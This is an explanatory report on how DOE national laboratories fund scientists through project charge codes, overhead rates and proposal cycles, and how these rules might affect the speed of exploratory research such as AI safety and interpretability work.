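# How project funding, overhead charges and proposal cycles affect the speed of research at US national laboratories

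## How the US national laboratories are run and paid

The US Department of Energy (DOE) has 17 national laboratories, which do research on nuclear weapons, basic science, energy technology and nuclear waste cleanup. Scientists there usually charge their working hours to projects that a sponsor has approved, rather than drawing their pay from one general research budget. Each project also pays a share of the laboratory's common costs, such as buildings, security and administration. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) mostly pay for their research teams, and the computers those teams use, from a central budget. This difference may affect how fast research moves, especially when researchers cannot say in advance what they will need to do, as in much research on AI safety.

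### Government ownership, contractor operation

The laboratory system grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, for which the government set up Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. Gallo (2026) writes in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a background report for Congress, that many people believed then, and still do, that the federal government was too inflexible an employer to recruit and keep good scientists. The government therefore chose to own the laboratories and hire others to run them.

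The government hires a management and operating contractor to run each national laboratory except the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which it runs directly, as Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues (2015) noted in a review for Congress. The contractor can be a university, a company, a non-profit or a partnership of these. It employs the staff, so many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to them. The University of California, for example, holds the contract for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and is a partner in Triad National Security, which runs Los Alamos.

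The other 16 are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). An FFRDC is a research organisation that a contractor runs for a federal agency to meet a long-term need that neither the agency's staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well. Gallo counts 41 across the government. Their contractors may see sensitive government data and other firms' proprietary data, but may not use that access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. An FFRDC may work for other agencies when the private sector lacks the capability. A contract lasts up to five years, and the agency can renew it repeatedly; Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same one since 1964. The projects inside a laboratory, however, depend on money that Congress usually appropriates a year at a time and that DOE releases for defined pieces of work.

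In August 2026, DOE issued new versions of the directives that govern daily operations at its sites. In *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), DOE officials promised that scientists would have more time for research and that the laboratories would operate more quickly and flexibly. They cited three decades of outside reviews that had found the directives needlessly complex. They did not estimate how many hours the changes would save.

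### Three groups of laboratories

Each laboratory has a steward, the DOE office that oversees it. The Office of Science oversees ten laboratories, which do basic research and run large instruments, such as X-ray sources and supercomputers, that outside scientists can also use. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of DOE, oversees three, whose main task is to keep US nuclear weapons safe and reliable without test explosions. Offices with more practical missions oversee the other four, one each: nuclear energy, fossil fuels, renewable energy and efficiency, and environmental cleanup. DOE has recently reorganised and renamed some of these offices. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory is now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies.

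The table shows the total for each group, summed from the amounts for individual laboratories in the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026). The figures are gross amounts for fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026) and exclude money from other sponsors.

| Steward | Laboratories | DOE money, fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Science | Ames, Argonne, Brookhaven, Fermilab, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Princeton Plasma Physics, SLAC, Thomas Jefferson | $7.4 billion |
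| NNSA | Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Sandia | $11.0 billion |
| Applied offices | Idaho, National Energy Technology, National Laboratory of the Rockies, Savannah River | $3.0 billion |

The three NNSA laboratories receive about half of the total. Los Alamos alone received $5.1 billion, roughly a hundred times as much as Ames, the smallest.

A laboratory's steward is not always its main source of money. Ames, which Iowa State University runs for the Office of Science, received $48.9 million from DOE in fiscal 2026, but only $18.2 million came from the Office of Science. An applied office, Critical Minerals and Energy Innovation, supplied $30.2 million, nearly all of it for work on materials and manufacturing. DOE's *FY 2027 Laboratory Tables* (2026) list $1.2 billion for Livermore in 2026 under research and engineering for the nuclear stockpile, including $238 million for simulation and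 computing. The Office of Science added about $51 million. A computer scientist at Livermore may therefore work within one very large weapons programme, while a colleague at a smaller laboratory may depend on several modest projects for different offices.

### From Congress to a scientist's hours

The path of a single dollar shows how the parts fit together. Suppose that it pays for computing research at Berkeley Lab.

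Congress provides the money through the Energy and Water Development appropriations bill. The bill typically passes once a year and funds the Department of Energy (DOE), the Army Corps of Engineers' civil works and several smaller agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations* (2026). When the annual budget is late, a stopgap law called a continuing resolution keeps the government running.

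Within DOE, money goes to programme offices, each of which manages one field of research. For fiscal 2026 the Office of Science had $8.25 billion. Of this, $1.116 billion went to its programme for Advanced Scientific Computing Research, which covers applied mathematics, computer science and supercomputers, according to DOE's *Science/Budget in Brief*. The programme office then divides its money among sites. About a quarter of it, $285.8 million, went to Berkeley Lab, according to DOE's *Funding by Site Detail*, and DOE listed another $120 million without naming a site. These sums also pay for running large computing facilities, so a good part of the money never reaches projects that individual scientists could propose.

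The programme office tracks the money with a budget and reporting code, a line in DOE's accounts that ties the money to a purpose at a site. DOE's *Work Authorization System* (2005), a standing order, requires the laboratory to have both the funding, which arrives through a signed change to its contract, and a work authorization before it starts. The authorization contains a statement of work, a funding level, start and completion dates, reporting requirements and, where appropriate, milestones. The laboratory can then manage the individual tasks as it sees fit and move people and money between them, within any limits the programme office sets. A DOE contracting officer must sign any change to the scope, schedule or funding of the whole assignment. The order is still in force, and DOE and the contractor at Fermilab kept it in their contract when they updated a batch of directives on 18 August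 2026.

The laboratory then opens a project code, the account number to which scientists charge their hours and purchases for that work. Berkeley Lab requires all employees to charge their time to the projects that benefit from it. Finally, DOE reimburses the contractor for the costs that the contract allows.

Not all of the dollar buys research time. A direct cost belongs to one project: the hours that people work on it, a piece of equipment, a trip. Overhead, or indirect cost, is a shared expense that the laboratory spreads over all its projects, such as administration or the upkeep of buildings. The overhead rate is indirect cost divided by direct cost:

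overhead rate = total indirect costs ÷ total direct costs

At an overhead rate of 50 per cent, for example, a project with $100 of direct costs also pays $50 of overhead. Overhead is then a third of the $150 total, or about 33 cents of each dollar the project pays. "Overhead rate" can also mean the percentage that a laboratory adds to a particular price, which can be quite a different figure. Berkeley Lab generally requires each project to pay all its direct costs and its full share of overhead, whoever the sponsor is, and calls this full cost recovery.

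### Who pays for a scientist's time

A sponsor is the DOE office, other federal agency, company or foundation that pays for a project. A scientist's pay can come from three sources.

DOE programmes are the laboratories' largest source of funding. Glauthier and colleagues found that DOE provided $11.7 billion of the laboratories' $14.3 billion in total budgets in fiscal 2014.

Most of the remainder came from outside sponsors, through agreements that DOE calls Strategic Partnership Projects. Laboratories differ widely in how much they rely on such sponsors. Of Pacific Northwest's $910 million budget in 2014, only $580 million came from DOE. The Thomas Jefferson laboratory, which runs a particle accelerator in Virginia, has practically no sponsor other than DOE. Of the $181.7 million in federal money that it spent on research and development in fiscal 2024, all but about $4,000 came from DOE,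 according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federally financed R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers*. Outside money is seldom private. Federal sources paid for 98.5 per cent of research and development across all 41 centres that year, the National Center reports. Starting a project for an outside sponsor is at least as formal as starting one for DOE. Berkeley Lab, for example, may not begin the work until it has a signed agreement and DOE's local office has added the money to the laboratory's contract.

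The third source is Laboratory Directed Research and Development, a capped fund that the laboratory raises through overhead charges and spends on research it chooses.

A scientist can draw on all three funding sources in the same week, for example by spending three days on a DOE project, one on a study for the Department of Defense and one on an idea that the laboratory's own fund supports. The scientist charges each project's hours to a separate code and, when one of the projects ends, needs another code for those hours.

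### Exploratory research and how to measure its speed

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems pursue something their developers did not intend. It includes testing models for dangerous abilities, training them to behave reliably and monitoring them in use. Interpretability is the branch that studies what happens inside an AI model when it produces an output. A typical experiment changes some of the numbers a model computes while producing an answer and records how the answer changes. Such work needs compute, meaning processor time for training, running or studying models, and often little else besides the researchers' time. An experiment may take an afternoon, and its result can make the rest of the plan pointless or suggest a better one. A question about one model may also become less interesting when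 the next model appears.

Research of this kind seems to call for agility, a word that officials use freely and rarely define. Three quantities make it measurable.

- **Time from idea to first experiment.** This is the number of days between a researcher's first written description of an idea and the first run that tests it. At a national laboratory it can include writing a proposal, waiting for a decision and waiting for the money and the authorization.
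- **Freedom to change direction.** When early results point elsewhere, somebody may have to approve the new plan. The measure is who that person is, and how long the approval takes. A laboratory can rearrange tasks inside a work authorization without much trouble, but a new scope needs signatures.
- **Freedom to stop.** This is what a team loses if it drops a project that is not working. Where pay depends on project codes, the team may lose the source of its salaries along with the project, which is a reason to carry on.

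A project can do well on one of the three and badly on another. A scientist may wait a year for a broad three-year award and then be free to change course every week. A company team may start work on an idea the same afternoon and lose its compute a month later because managers want it for a product. A high score on all three doesn't make the research good, since some projects, such as building a particle detector, need years of steady work on a fixed plan.

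No published study appears to have directly measured how project funding, with its overhead charges and proposal cycles, affects exploratory and fast-changing research, particularly in AI safety and interpretability. A proper test would take similar teams with similar ideas, fund some by project and others centrally, and record the three quantities for each. Comparing a laboratory with a company cannot replace this test, because the two also differ in wealth, salaries, security rules, access to the newest models, and the purpose of their work.

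The remaining evidence is indirect. Accounting rules set out what a scientist must do before charging an hour, but not how long that takes. Cost data show how much of a project's money goes to overhead, but a high overhead rate does not by itself mean a delay. The dates of funding calls and awards are more direct evidence because they give actual waiting times, at least for formal competitions. Official reviews of the laboratories rest largely on interviews with people who know the system well and often have a stake in changing it. DOE's reports on its own programmes and AI companies' statements about their spending come from interested parties, and the companies disclose only what they choose to. Economists and others have compared forms of research funding more rigorously, but they studied other scientists and institutions. Individual safety and interpretability projects can show that something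 is possible under one system or the other, but not how often it happens.

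## The rules for charging a scientist's time to projects

Scientists at national laboratories must charge every hour they work to a project code, and written policies determine which codes they may use. Berkeley Lab publishes its policies, so readers can trace the process from when the money arrives to the monthly timecard, and from a salary to the price a sponsor pays.

### Before the work starts

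Berkeley Lab's *Financial Management Core Principles* (2022) prohibits starting work, ordering equipment or committing to hire someone until the money reaches the lab's contract. Neither a DOE-approved funding plan nor a contract award is enough.

A scientist may therefore know that an award is coming and have a computer available, but still have no charge code for the time needed to start the work. Awards from outside sponsors sometimes qualify for bridge funding, which is temporary money that covers a gap and is overseen by the laboratory's budget officer.

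Once the project is open, the scientist may spend its money only on the approved purpose and within the approved dates. Berkeley Lab also forbids staff to mix one sponsor's money with another's. Two projects may share a cost that benefits both, but nobody may use a second source to supplement a federally funded project. The laboratory advises staff to ask its finance specialists before they use more than one source for a project.

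These limits matter most when an early result suggests a new line of research. For instance, scientists could make many more changes of plan within a project to study the reliability of neural networks than within one to test a single named method on a single named model.

### Filling in the timecard

At Berkeley Lab, supervisors tell staff which codes to charge (*LETS Training & Resources*). *Time and Labor Reporting* (2026) sets out the lab's detailed rules. A full-time scientist on a fixed salary submits one time card a month, in units of at least half a day. Salaried engineers use quarter-hours. The lab encourages people to record their time daily, but salaried staff need not report which days they worked on each project. At the end of the period, each employee certifies that the card is accurate and that a supervisor or work lead authorized the work. A supervisor or work lead then approves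 the card.

Scientists must charge their time to the projects they worked on, even if the budget planned a different split. Berkeley Lab tells its staff to treat individual budget plans as guidelines only. If a scientist's plan allots half her month to a project but she spends only a third of it there, she charges a third. She can usually shift working days between funded projects, as long as her supervisor agrees, the work fits each project's purpose and neither project runs out of funds.

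Long hours complicate the arithmetic. The card for a month with 22 working days must add up to 176 hours, however many the scientist worked. Berkeley Lab gives the example of someone who worked 200 hours: 40 on Project A and 80 each on Projects B and C. Each project pays for its share of the 176:

Project A: 40 ÷ 200 × 176 = 35.2 hours

Projects B and C: 80 ÷ 200 × 176 = 70.4 hours each

The laboratory rounds these figures to 36, 70 and 70 hours so that they add up to 176. The three sponsors therefore pay for 176 hours of work and get 200.

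The same method makes it awkward to try out an idea in the evenings. Suppose the 40 hours on Project A had gone into an experiment with no sponsor. If the scientist counts them as work, a fifth of her salary has to be charged to a code that does not exist. If she leaves them off, Projects B and C pay for 88 hours each and the card looks normal, but it omits some of her work. The rules don't show how managers apply them. An hour spent on a side question can easily go unrecorded on a card kept in half-day units, and few supervisors would be in a position to notice.

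Staff can correct a time card later, but should request the change within 90 days. A resource analyst, who looks after a division's accounts, moves the hours from one project to another. The system then notifies the employee and the manager, who have five business days to object. Larger transfers need another approval. Under an older list of rules from Berkeley Lab's finance office, transfers had to be necessary, appropriate and fully documented, so a scientist should not temporarily charge hours to a well-funded project while waiting for another award.

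### Training, proposals and ideas without a sponsor

Some hours do not belong to any one project. Sandia's *Time Charging for Training* divides training according to its purpose:

- The human resources department pays centrally for compulsory courses and leadership programmes.
- A division's overhead budget pays for its own job-specific courses and for skills that employees choose to learn.
- A project pays for the training that it requires, whether its money comes from a sponsor or from Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD).

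Codes differ by division, so employees ask a business administrator which one to use. Sandia similarly charges time spent on professional and career development to the projects that benefit from it, which may be research projects or overhead accounts.

By that logic, an afternoon spent reading papers for a project should be charged to that project's code. General reading to keep up with a field is harder to classify because it benefits no single sponsor. It would have to count as professional development or be charged to an overhead budget.

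Paying for proposal writing raises a similar problem. Berkeley Lab groups its research divisions into areas, and each area collects an overhead charge, which the laboratory calls a burden, to pay for its management. The charge covers the area's pool, an account that gathers shared costs before the laboratory spreads them over projects. Berkeley Lab's *Associate Lab Directorate (ALD) Area Burden Costs* (2023) allows an area's pool to pay support staff for general business development and for reviewing work proposals, but not for assignments that benefit a particular division or project. A scientist who writes a proposal for her own group would therefore probably have to charge her time to her division's overhead budget.

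The rule for research itself is much stricter. Berkeley Lab staff may charge research only to projects that DOE, another sponsor or the contractor itself funds directly. The only exception is LDRD, which is paid for from overhead and awarded competitively. Berkeley Lab's *LDRD Program Announces FY26 Projects* (2025) reports that, for fiscal 2026, the laboratory had received 170 submissions and funded 113 projects, worth $25.7 million. Outside LDRD, overhead money may help a scientist find a sponsor for an experiment, but it cannot pay her to run a small version first to test the idea.

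### When projects do not fill the year

A salaried employee must account for all of her working time each month, so a scientist with nine months of project money needs charge codes for the other three months of the year. She may be able to charge some of that time to a colleague's project, but only if her work benefits it.

If no such place exists, Berkeley Lab allows the area's overhead pool to cover the wages of employees "between assignments". The policy sets no maximum period. But the pool may not pay for research, so at least on paper, a scientist paid from it cannot do the work she was hired to do. The pool can also help with the costs when a small project ends suddenly. When a major research programme closes, the programme is supposed to pay those costs itself.

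The area's other projects pay for these gaps, because the area charges its burden mainly on their wages. Suppose that all staff earn the same, that those projects pay for 200 years of staff time in a year, and that 20 scientists each have a three-month gap. The gaps add up to five years of wages, which adds 2.5 per cent to what each project pays for labour. Gaps for one or two people barely change that cost. But if many projects end at once, the area's scientists become more expensive just when they need new sponsors.

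### From a salary to the price of a year

The price starts with pay. Berkeley Lab calculates the labour cost before overhead as follows:

wage expense = salary × paid leave factor × (1 + payroll burden rate)

The paid leave factor covers holidays and sick days, when staff are paid without working on a project. The payroll burden covers benefits. The laboratory then adds its overhead charges, which Berkeley Lab's *Indirect Burdens Applied to Training Fellowships and Sponsored Research Career Development Projects* (2023) defines. The main ones cover area and division management, site-wide services, general administration and LDRD. Smaller ones cover minor construction and the University of California's head office.

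Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory in Illinois, lists a full set of rates in its budget presentation *Indirect Stack FY20 v FY21 method and impact*. The calculation below uses these planning rates for fiscal 2021, so it illustrates the method and does not give a current cost. It assumes a salary of $150,000, including paid leave, and 30 per cent for benefits.

| Step | Rate | Amount added | Running total |
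|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | – | – | $150,000 |
| Benefits (assumed) | 30% | $45,000 | $195,000 |
| Scientist's own organisation ("Program Support") | 12.4% | $24,180 | $219,180 |
| Site-wide services ("Common Site Support") | 42.75% | $93,699 | $312,879 |
| General and administrative | 23% | $71,962 | $384,842 |
| LDRD | 1.4% | $5,388 | $390,230 |

Each rate applies to the running total in the row above, which already contains the earlier charges. The four overhead percentages add up to only 79.55, but together they slightly more than double the cost of labour:

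1.124 × 1.4275 × 1.23 × 1.014 = 2.0012

The sponsor pays about 2.6 times the salary. Site-wide services and general administration make up 85 per cent of the overhead, and LDRD less than 3 per cent. If the scientist works 1,800 hours in the year, each hour costs about $217, and a four-hour experiment costs roughly $870, not counting equipment or computing.

The price of a scientist's time also depends on how the laboratory spreads its overhead. In fiscal 2020, Fermilab added 93 per cent to the labour cost of scientists like the one in the example and 30 per cent to ordinary purchases. For 2021, it planned a new method that would add 100 per cent to labour and only about 5 per cent to purchases. The budget office estimated that the change would raise personnel costs across the laboratory's programmes by $5.8 million and cut the cost of purchases by $5.4 million. Because theoretical physics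 spends mostly on labour and buys little, the bill for one line of it would rise by about $135,000, even with salaries unchanged.

According to Berkeley Lab's *General and Administrative (G&A) Expenses* (2023), the laboratory does not charge general administration on materials and subcontracts. A project might therefore pay less overhead on computing bought from an outside company than on staff time of the same cost, although purchases carry a separate charge.

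Sponsors cannot be certain in advance what a scientist's time will cost. Berkeley Lab sets its rate for general administration from a forecast, aiming to recover exactly what it spends from that pool. If the forecast is badly wrong, the laboratory revises the rate and backdates it to the start of the fiscal year. An hour worked in October can therefore become more expensive the following summer, when the project may have little money left to cover the difference.

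The sponsor and the subject of the work can also change the price. Berkeley Lab's *Office of National & Homeland Security Burden* (2023) adds an oversight charge to projects for the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies or NNSA, so an AI security study for one of these sponsors would carry it. Berkeley Lab exempts formal training fellowships from nearly all overhead charges if a selection board chooses a named early-career person and a mentor supervises the training. Using the figures in the table and ignoring travel and purchases, this exemption would cut the price of the year from $390,230 to $195,000.

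### Outside customers and the law

The U.S. Code's *Activities of Department of Energy facilities*, which Congress enacted in 1998, requires DOE to charge outside customers the full cost of their work, including direct costs and associated overhead such as site-wide costs. DOE must also add a federal administrative charge of up to 3 per cent, which it may waive for small businesses, universities, non-profits, and state and local governments. The law also let DOE test lower overhead charges at selected sites in a pilot programme that had to end by September 2003.

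The Department of Energy's *Pricing of Departmental Materials and Services* (2018), an order last changed in October 2024, sets the current terms. Under this order, outside customers pay for LDRD as part of overhead. DOE has set the administrative charge at 1 per cent for money committed since 1 October 2025. In the example, this adds $3,902 and brings the year's total to $394,132. At the legal maximum of 3 per cent, the charge would be $11,707.

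DOE now exempts every domestic group that the law allows it to, along with tribal governments and certain federal work, such as projects for the Department of Homeland Security. The exemption depends on who signs the agreement with DOE, regardless of where that customer got the money. A US non-profit foundation that sponsored the scientist's year would save the $3,902 but still owe about $195,000 in overhead, which is a problem for foundations that limit the overhead they will pay.

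Discounts on the overhead itself are possible but hard to get. DOE's chief financial officer must approve each one, after several other officials have done so. A discount lasts at most four years and must be recertified after two. The DOE office that requests it must pay the difference from its own budget, so the cost moves from the customer to a DOE programme.

The Department of Energy normally lets outside researchers use its large shared facilities, such as X-ray sources, accelerators and supercomputers, for free if laboratory managers approve the proposal and the users do not keep the results proprietary. Companies doing proprietary work generally pay the full cost. An outside team with an approved proposal could use a supercomputer for free but have to pay thousands of dollars for a few weeks of a laboratory scientist's help.

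For projects that DOE itself funds, which the 1998 law does not cover, the obligation comes from the laboratory's contract and the federal Cost Accounting Standards. These standards require contractors to treat similar costs consistently and to divide shared costs among projects in proportion to how much each project benefits from or causes them.

### What the rules protect, and who checks

These rules are meant to ensure that public money is spent as intended. Federal and state taxpayers supply roughly 95 per cent of Berkeley Lab's funding, and Congress provides the federal part for particular purposes. If a scientist charged a week of work for the Department of Defense to a basic science project, she would move public money from one purpose to another without anyone having approved the change. The same principle, which the finance office's old list at Berkeley Lab calls "No Subsidies",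 applies to overhead. A company that paid less than its share would leave other sponsors to make up the rest.

This is a good argument against hidden transfers, and a laboratory that ignored it would soon lose its sponsors' trust. But it leaves open how narrow each purpose needs to be. A single code for several years of research on AI reliability would be as honest as ten codes for specific tasks, and would leave the scientist far freer to change the research plan. LDRD also shows that a subsidy can be acceptable if it is open and limited, since every sponsor that pays the charge supports research it did not choose.

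Auditors check the accounts, but it can take years. *The Regents of the University of California's Costs Incurred and Claimed*, a DOE Office of Inspector General report published in March 2026, covers Berkeley Lab's costs for the fiscal year that ended in September 2021. The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which did the audit, questioned about $6.4 million because the university had put its management fee into one of the overhead pools. The university rejected the finding. DOE had already decided that the university had earned the fee, so the dispute was about how to account for it.

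The auditors also found that errors in accounting for several purchase orders had made the bases for three overhead charges too small. A smaller base means a higher rate for each project. The university agreed and said that the laboratory had found, corrected and reported the mistake in November 2021, before the audit began. Neither finding concerned scientists' timecards.

DOE used to rely on Berkeley Lab's internal auditors to review the laboratory's operations, but the lab's finance staff now expect the Defense Contract Audit Agency to audit it every year.

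## What the cost figures show about laboratory overhead

Glauthier and colleagues, the commission that reviewed the national laboratories for Congress in 2015, compared the laboratories' overhead rates with those of leading research universities because critics often say that overhead makes the laboratories too expensive. They concluded that the NNSA laboratories had higher rates than the universities and that the other laboratories had roughly the same rates. That seems about right for fiscal 2014, the year the data describe, but the other laboratories' rates match the universities' less closely than they appear to.

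### Laboratories and universities compared

The commission calculated an overhead rate for each laboratory and averaged the rates within each group. It took the data from the Institutional Cost Report, in which DOE's contractors sort their spending into standard categories. Nobody audits this report, although the laboratories review each other's entries. The averages leave out Savannah River, the National Energy Technology Laboratory and apparently Idaho, which is missing from the commission's list.

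In these figures, indirect cost averaged 79 per cent of direct cost at the three NNSA laboratories and 50 per cent at the others. Overhead was therefore about 44 cents of each dollar spent at the NNSA laboratories and 33 cents elsewhere. The commission attributed the difference to old facilities, nuclear materials and the security that weapons work requires.

Universities keep their accounts differently, so the commission made three adjustments before comparing them with the laboratories:

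- **Construction.** Laboratories count a major building project as a direct cost in the year they spend the money, which enlarges the direct total and lowers the overhead rate. The commission removed eight such projects, worth $320 million, from the direct costs of the Office of Science laboratories.
- **Maintenance.** NNSA pays for some repairs at its laboratories directly. The commission took this $88 million out of direct costs as well.
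- **Security.** NNSA also pays directly for much of the security at its laboratories. The commission counted this as overhead because security supports all the work on a site.

These changes raised the averages to 85 and 58 per cent, against an average official rate of 57 per cent at the universities. But the commission could not adjust for the cost of owning buildings. Unlike laboratories, universities include depreciation and interest in their overhead to recover the cost of building research centres over many years. Using public information from six universities, the commission estimated that depreciation and interest made up 14.5 percentage points of the universities' 57 per cent rate.

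A federal limit on universities partly offsets this. Since 1991, the government has reimbursed them for administration only up to 26 per cent of their direct costs. Their actual administrative costs averaged 30.9 per cent in a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, so the official rates leave out 4.9 points of real cost. The commission combined the two figures:

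14.5 − 4.9 = 9.6 points

It concluded that the laboratories' true rates could be about 10 points higher than its comparison showed.

| Group | As reported | After adjustment | With 10 points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA laboratories | 79% | 85% | 95% |
| Other laboratories | 50% | 58% | 68% |
| Leading research universities | – | 57% | 57% |

The commission still called the non-NNSA laboratories comparable to universities, partly because universities can spread some costs over teaching and other activities. Even with the extra 10 points, work with $100 of direct costs would cost $168 at a non-NNSA laboratory, 7 per cent more than the $157 it would cost at a university. At an NNSA laboratory it would cost $195, 24 per cent more than at a university.

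The error estimate does not account for another difference, in how universities and laboratories calculate overhead rates. Universities exclude large equipment purchases and most subcontract spending from the direct costs they use, while the laboratories' figures include subcontracts. A laboratory with $100 of direct costs, including $20 for subcontracts, and $50 of overhead has a rate of 50 per cent by its own method and 62.5 per cent by the universities' method.

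University associations argue that official rates understate their members' research costs. *Indirect Cost Rates and Recovery* (2026), a study by the consultancy Attain Partners, supports their argument with a 2023 survey in which universities' administrative costs averaged 35.4 per cent, above the 26 per cent limit. Using that average would reduce the commission's error from 10 points to about 5. But the average includes many smaller universities, which tend to have higher administrative costs. The average was about 32 per cent at universities that spent at least $400 million a year on research, which are closer to the commission's sample. Using this figure would leave an error of about 8 points.

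The Association of American Universities and COGR commissioned the study, and the Association of American Universities had sued DOE over a limit on overhead. Attain Partners also concluded that the national laboratories recover their indirect costs more fully than universities, chiefly because the government pays for most of their buildings and equipment in advance. Attain Partners inferred this from how the government funds the laboratories, and the study has no new cost data from them. Its figures come from a 1996 comparison by the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, in which indirect costs made up 31 per cent of total research costs at seven universities, 33 per cent at 13 federal laboratories and 36 per cent at 13 industrial firms.

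The industrial figure is old, but it shows that companies have overhead too. A company that funds a research team centrally still pays for its offices, security and administrators, even if it never includes those costs in the price of a project.

### The average rate and the price of a scientist's time

A laboratory with an average overhead rate of 50 per cent may add far more than that to a scientist's salary. Contractors typically put more overhead on labour than on materials, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2013). If a laboratory used the charges that Fermilab planned for 2021, about 100 per cent on labour and 5 per cent on purchases, and spent half of its direct costs on each, its average rate would be:

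(0.5 × 100%) + (0.5 × 5%) = 52.5%

This rate is close to the commission's unadjusted average for laboratories outside NNSA, yet a sponsor would pay twice the direct cost of a scientist's time. A project that spent 90 per cent of its direct costs on labour would have a rate of 90.5 per cent. An interpretability project with two researchers and little equipment would have a similarly high rate, unless it bought a lot of outside computing. A project that mainly bought instruments would have a rate much lower than the average.

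### How the rate changes when the spending does not

Suppose a laboratory has $100 million of direct costs and $50 million of overhead, an overhead rate of 50 per cent. It then starts billing projects individually for $10 million of computer support that it used to pay for from overhead. Direct costs rise to $110 million, overhead falls to $40 million and the rate drops to 36 per cent. The laboratory still spends $150 million, and the projects together still pay all of it.

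GAO's *Department of Energy* (2005) describes cases at DOE's five largest laboratories. Idaho's indirect cost rate fell by 32.1 per cent between fiscal 2000 and 2004, mainly because the contractor reclassified cleanup costs as direct before DOE split its contract in two. Los Alamos's rate rose by 10.4 per cent, nearly all of it in one quarter, after the director halted most work because of safety and security incidents. Programme spending fell during the shutdown, but overhead did not fall with it. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory treated all its costs as direct under its contract, so on paper it had no overhead.

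GAO concluded that indirect cost rates cannot be meaningfully compared across laboratories, and that a higher rate does not necessarily mean lower efficiency. An official at Livermore gave the example of desktop software, which one laboratory may let each programme buy as a direct cost while another buys a site licence through overhead. The site licence raises the second laboratory's overhead rate, but it may cost less than separate copies.

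DOE had tried to avoid the problem by defining 22 kinds of support cost, such as maintenance and procurement, and requiring contractors to report each one, whether they treated it as direct or indirect. The table shows these costs as a share of each laboratory's total spending, excluding security and major construction.

| Laboratory | Fiscal 2000 | Fiscal 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 52.5% | 46.3% |
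| Los Alamos | 39.7% | 42.9% |
| Oak Ridge | 36.6% | 35.8% |
| Livermore | 32.4% | 34.0% |
| Sandia | 33.5% | 33.7% |

By this measure, Livermore and Sandia spent a slightly smaller share of their money on support than Oak Ridge, an Office of Science laboratory. This casts doubt on the simple view that weapons laboratories are expensive, although these figures are ten years older than the commission's. Even the standard categories caused confusion, and reviewers found that Sandia had reported $8.8 million of maintenance as facilities management.

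The cost figures leave out what Glauthier and colleagues called "stealth overhead", the working time that staff lose to excessive administration. This may be the most important omission for the speed of research. If a scientist spends a day on a project's paperwork and charges it to the project, the accounts record that day as a direct cost. A laboratory could therefore lower its overhead rate by cutting administrative staff and leaving the forms to its scientists, who would then have less time for experiments. The commission was greatly concerned about this loss but could not measure it with financial data.

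### What audits found at the weapons laboratories

When GAO examined the subject again in 2013, NNSA officials said that indirect costs made up about half of the three NNSA laboratories' budgets. That is an overhead rate of roughly 100 per cent, somewhat above the commission's later figure.

GAO found that the contractors differed at every step of the accounting. In fiscal 2012, Los Alamos put around $180 million through service centres, which bill programmes and departments for services such as computing and telecommunications. Livermore put only about $20 million through them, because it had concluded that an overhead pool was cheaper to run. One of the three laboratories had four overhead pools and another had 11. Los Alamos added a general administration charge to materials and subcontracts, while Livermore did not, so the same order for outside computing could carry different overhead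 charges at the two sites.

The laboratories also changed how they charge overhead, which makes it hard to compare even a single laboratory's figures over time. Livermore, for example, cut the number of overhead rates it used from 184 to 12 between 2005 and 2013. Having fewer rates may make projects easier to price, but it does not lower their average cost.

Some sponsors of work at Livermore paid more than their share of overhead. In 2009, NNSA's finance office found that the laboratory was charging too little overhead to the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser for fusion research, during its construction. NNSA let the arrangement continue until October 2012 to avoid disrupting the programme. Eighteen other programmes, including some sponsored by the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, had to carry more of the overhead. GAO put the costs involved at about $134 million for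 fiscal 2013.

Between 2009 and 2012, internal auditors at each of the three laboratories found that employees had not always charged their hours on timecards to the work they had done. One Los Alamos employee described a case in which hours were moved between programmes to prevent a cost overrun. The laboratories agreed to improve their guidance and training, and NNSA officials considered the problems insignificant relative to total costs.

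In practice, then, projects were somewhat less separate than the written rules suggest. But the findings GAO describes do not show how often staff moved hours between projects, or whether anyone did so to try a new idea. Scientists who used this freedom would be breaking the rules, so it is a poor basis for planning research.

### Attempts to standardise the figures

Glauthier and colleagues recommended that DOE publish every laboratory's overhead rate once a year. They also saw an incentive for laboratories to keep their rates down, since they compete with one another for projects and a cheaper laboratory may have an advantage.

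In a law for fiscal 2017, Congress required NNSA to introduce common financial reporting by December 2020, as far as practicable. According to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025), 17 of the 19 recommendations open two years earlier still needed work in July 2025. Contractors keep their own accounting systems and use professional judgment to convert their figures to NNSA's categories. NNSA had begun to check these conversions but had not yet scheduled meetings with most of the contractors at sites that other DOE offices oversee.

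DOE settled one long dispute over what its other laboratories should report. Since 1 October 2025, contractors must report the indirect costs of all NNSA-funded work every month in a standard form. This should eventually make comparisons easier, at least for NNSA's money, but it does not reduce the overhead charged to projects.

DOE expects the recent cut in the administrative charge for outside customers to save non-federal customers only about $4 million a year in total, according to PolicyRisk (2026), a summary of a proposed DOE pricing rule.

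### The 15 per cent cap

In April 2025, the Department of Energy (2025) announced that it would stop using universities' negotiated overhead rates and pay 15 per cent on all its grants to them. It planned to end existing grants that did not comply. In a press release, the Department of Energy (2025) projected savings of more than $405 million a year.

The savings would have come from paying less of the universities' costs, whether or not those costs fell. For work with $100 of direct costs and no large purchases or subcontracts, a university with the average official rate in the commission's study would have received $115 instead of $157. A laboratory charging $150 would then have looked very expensive by comparison, although neither institution's efficiency had changed.

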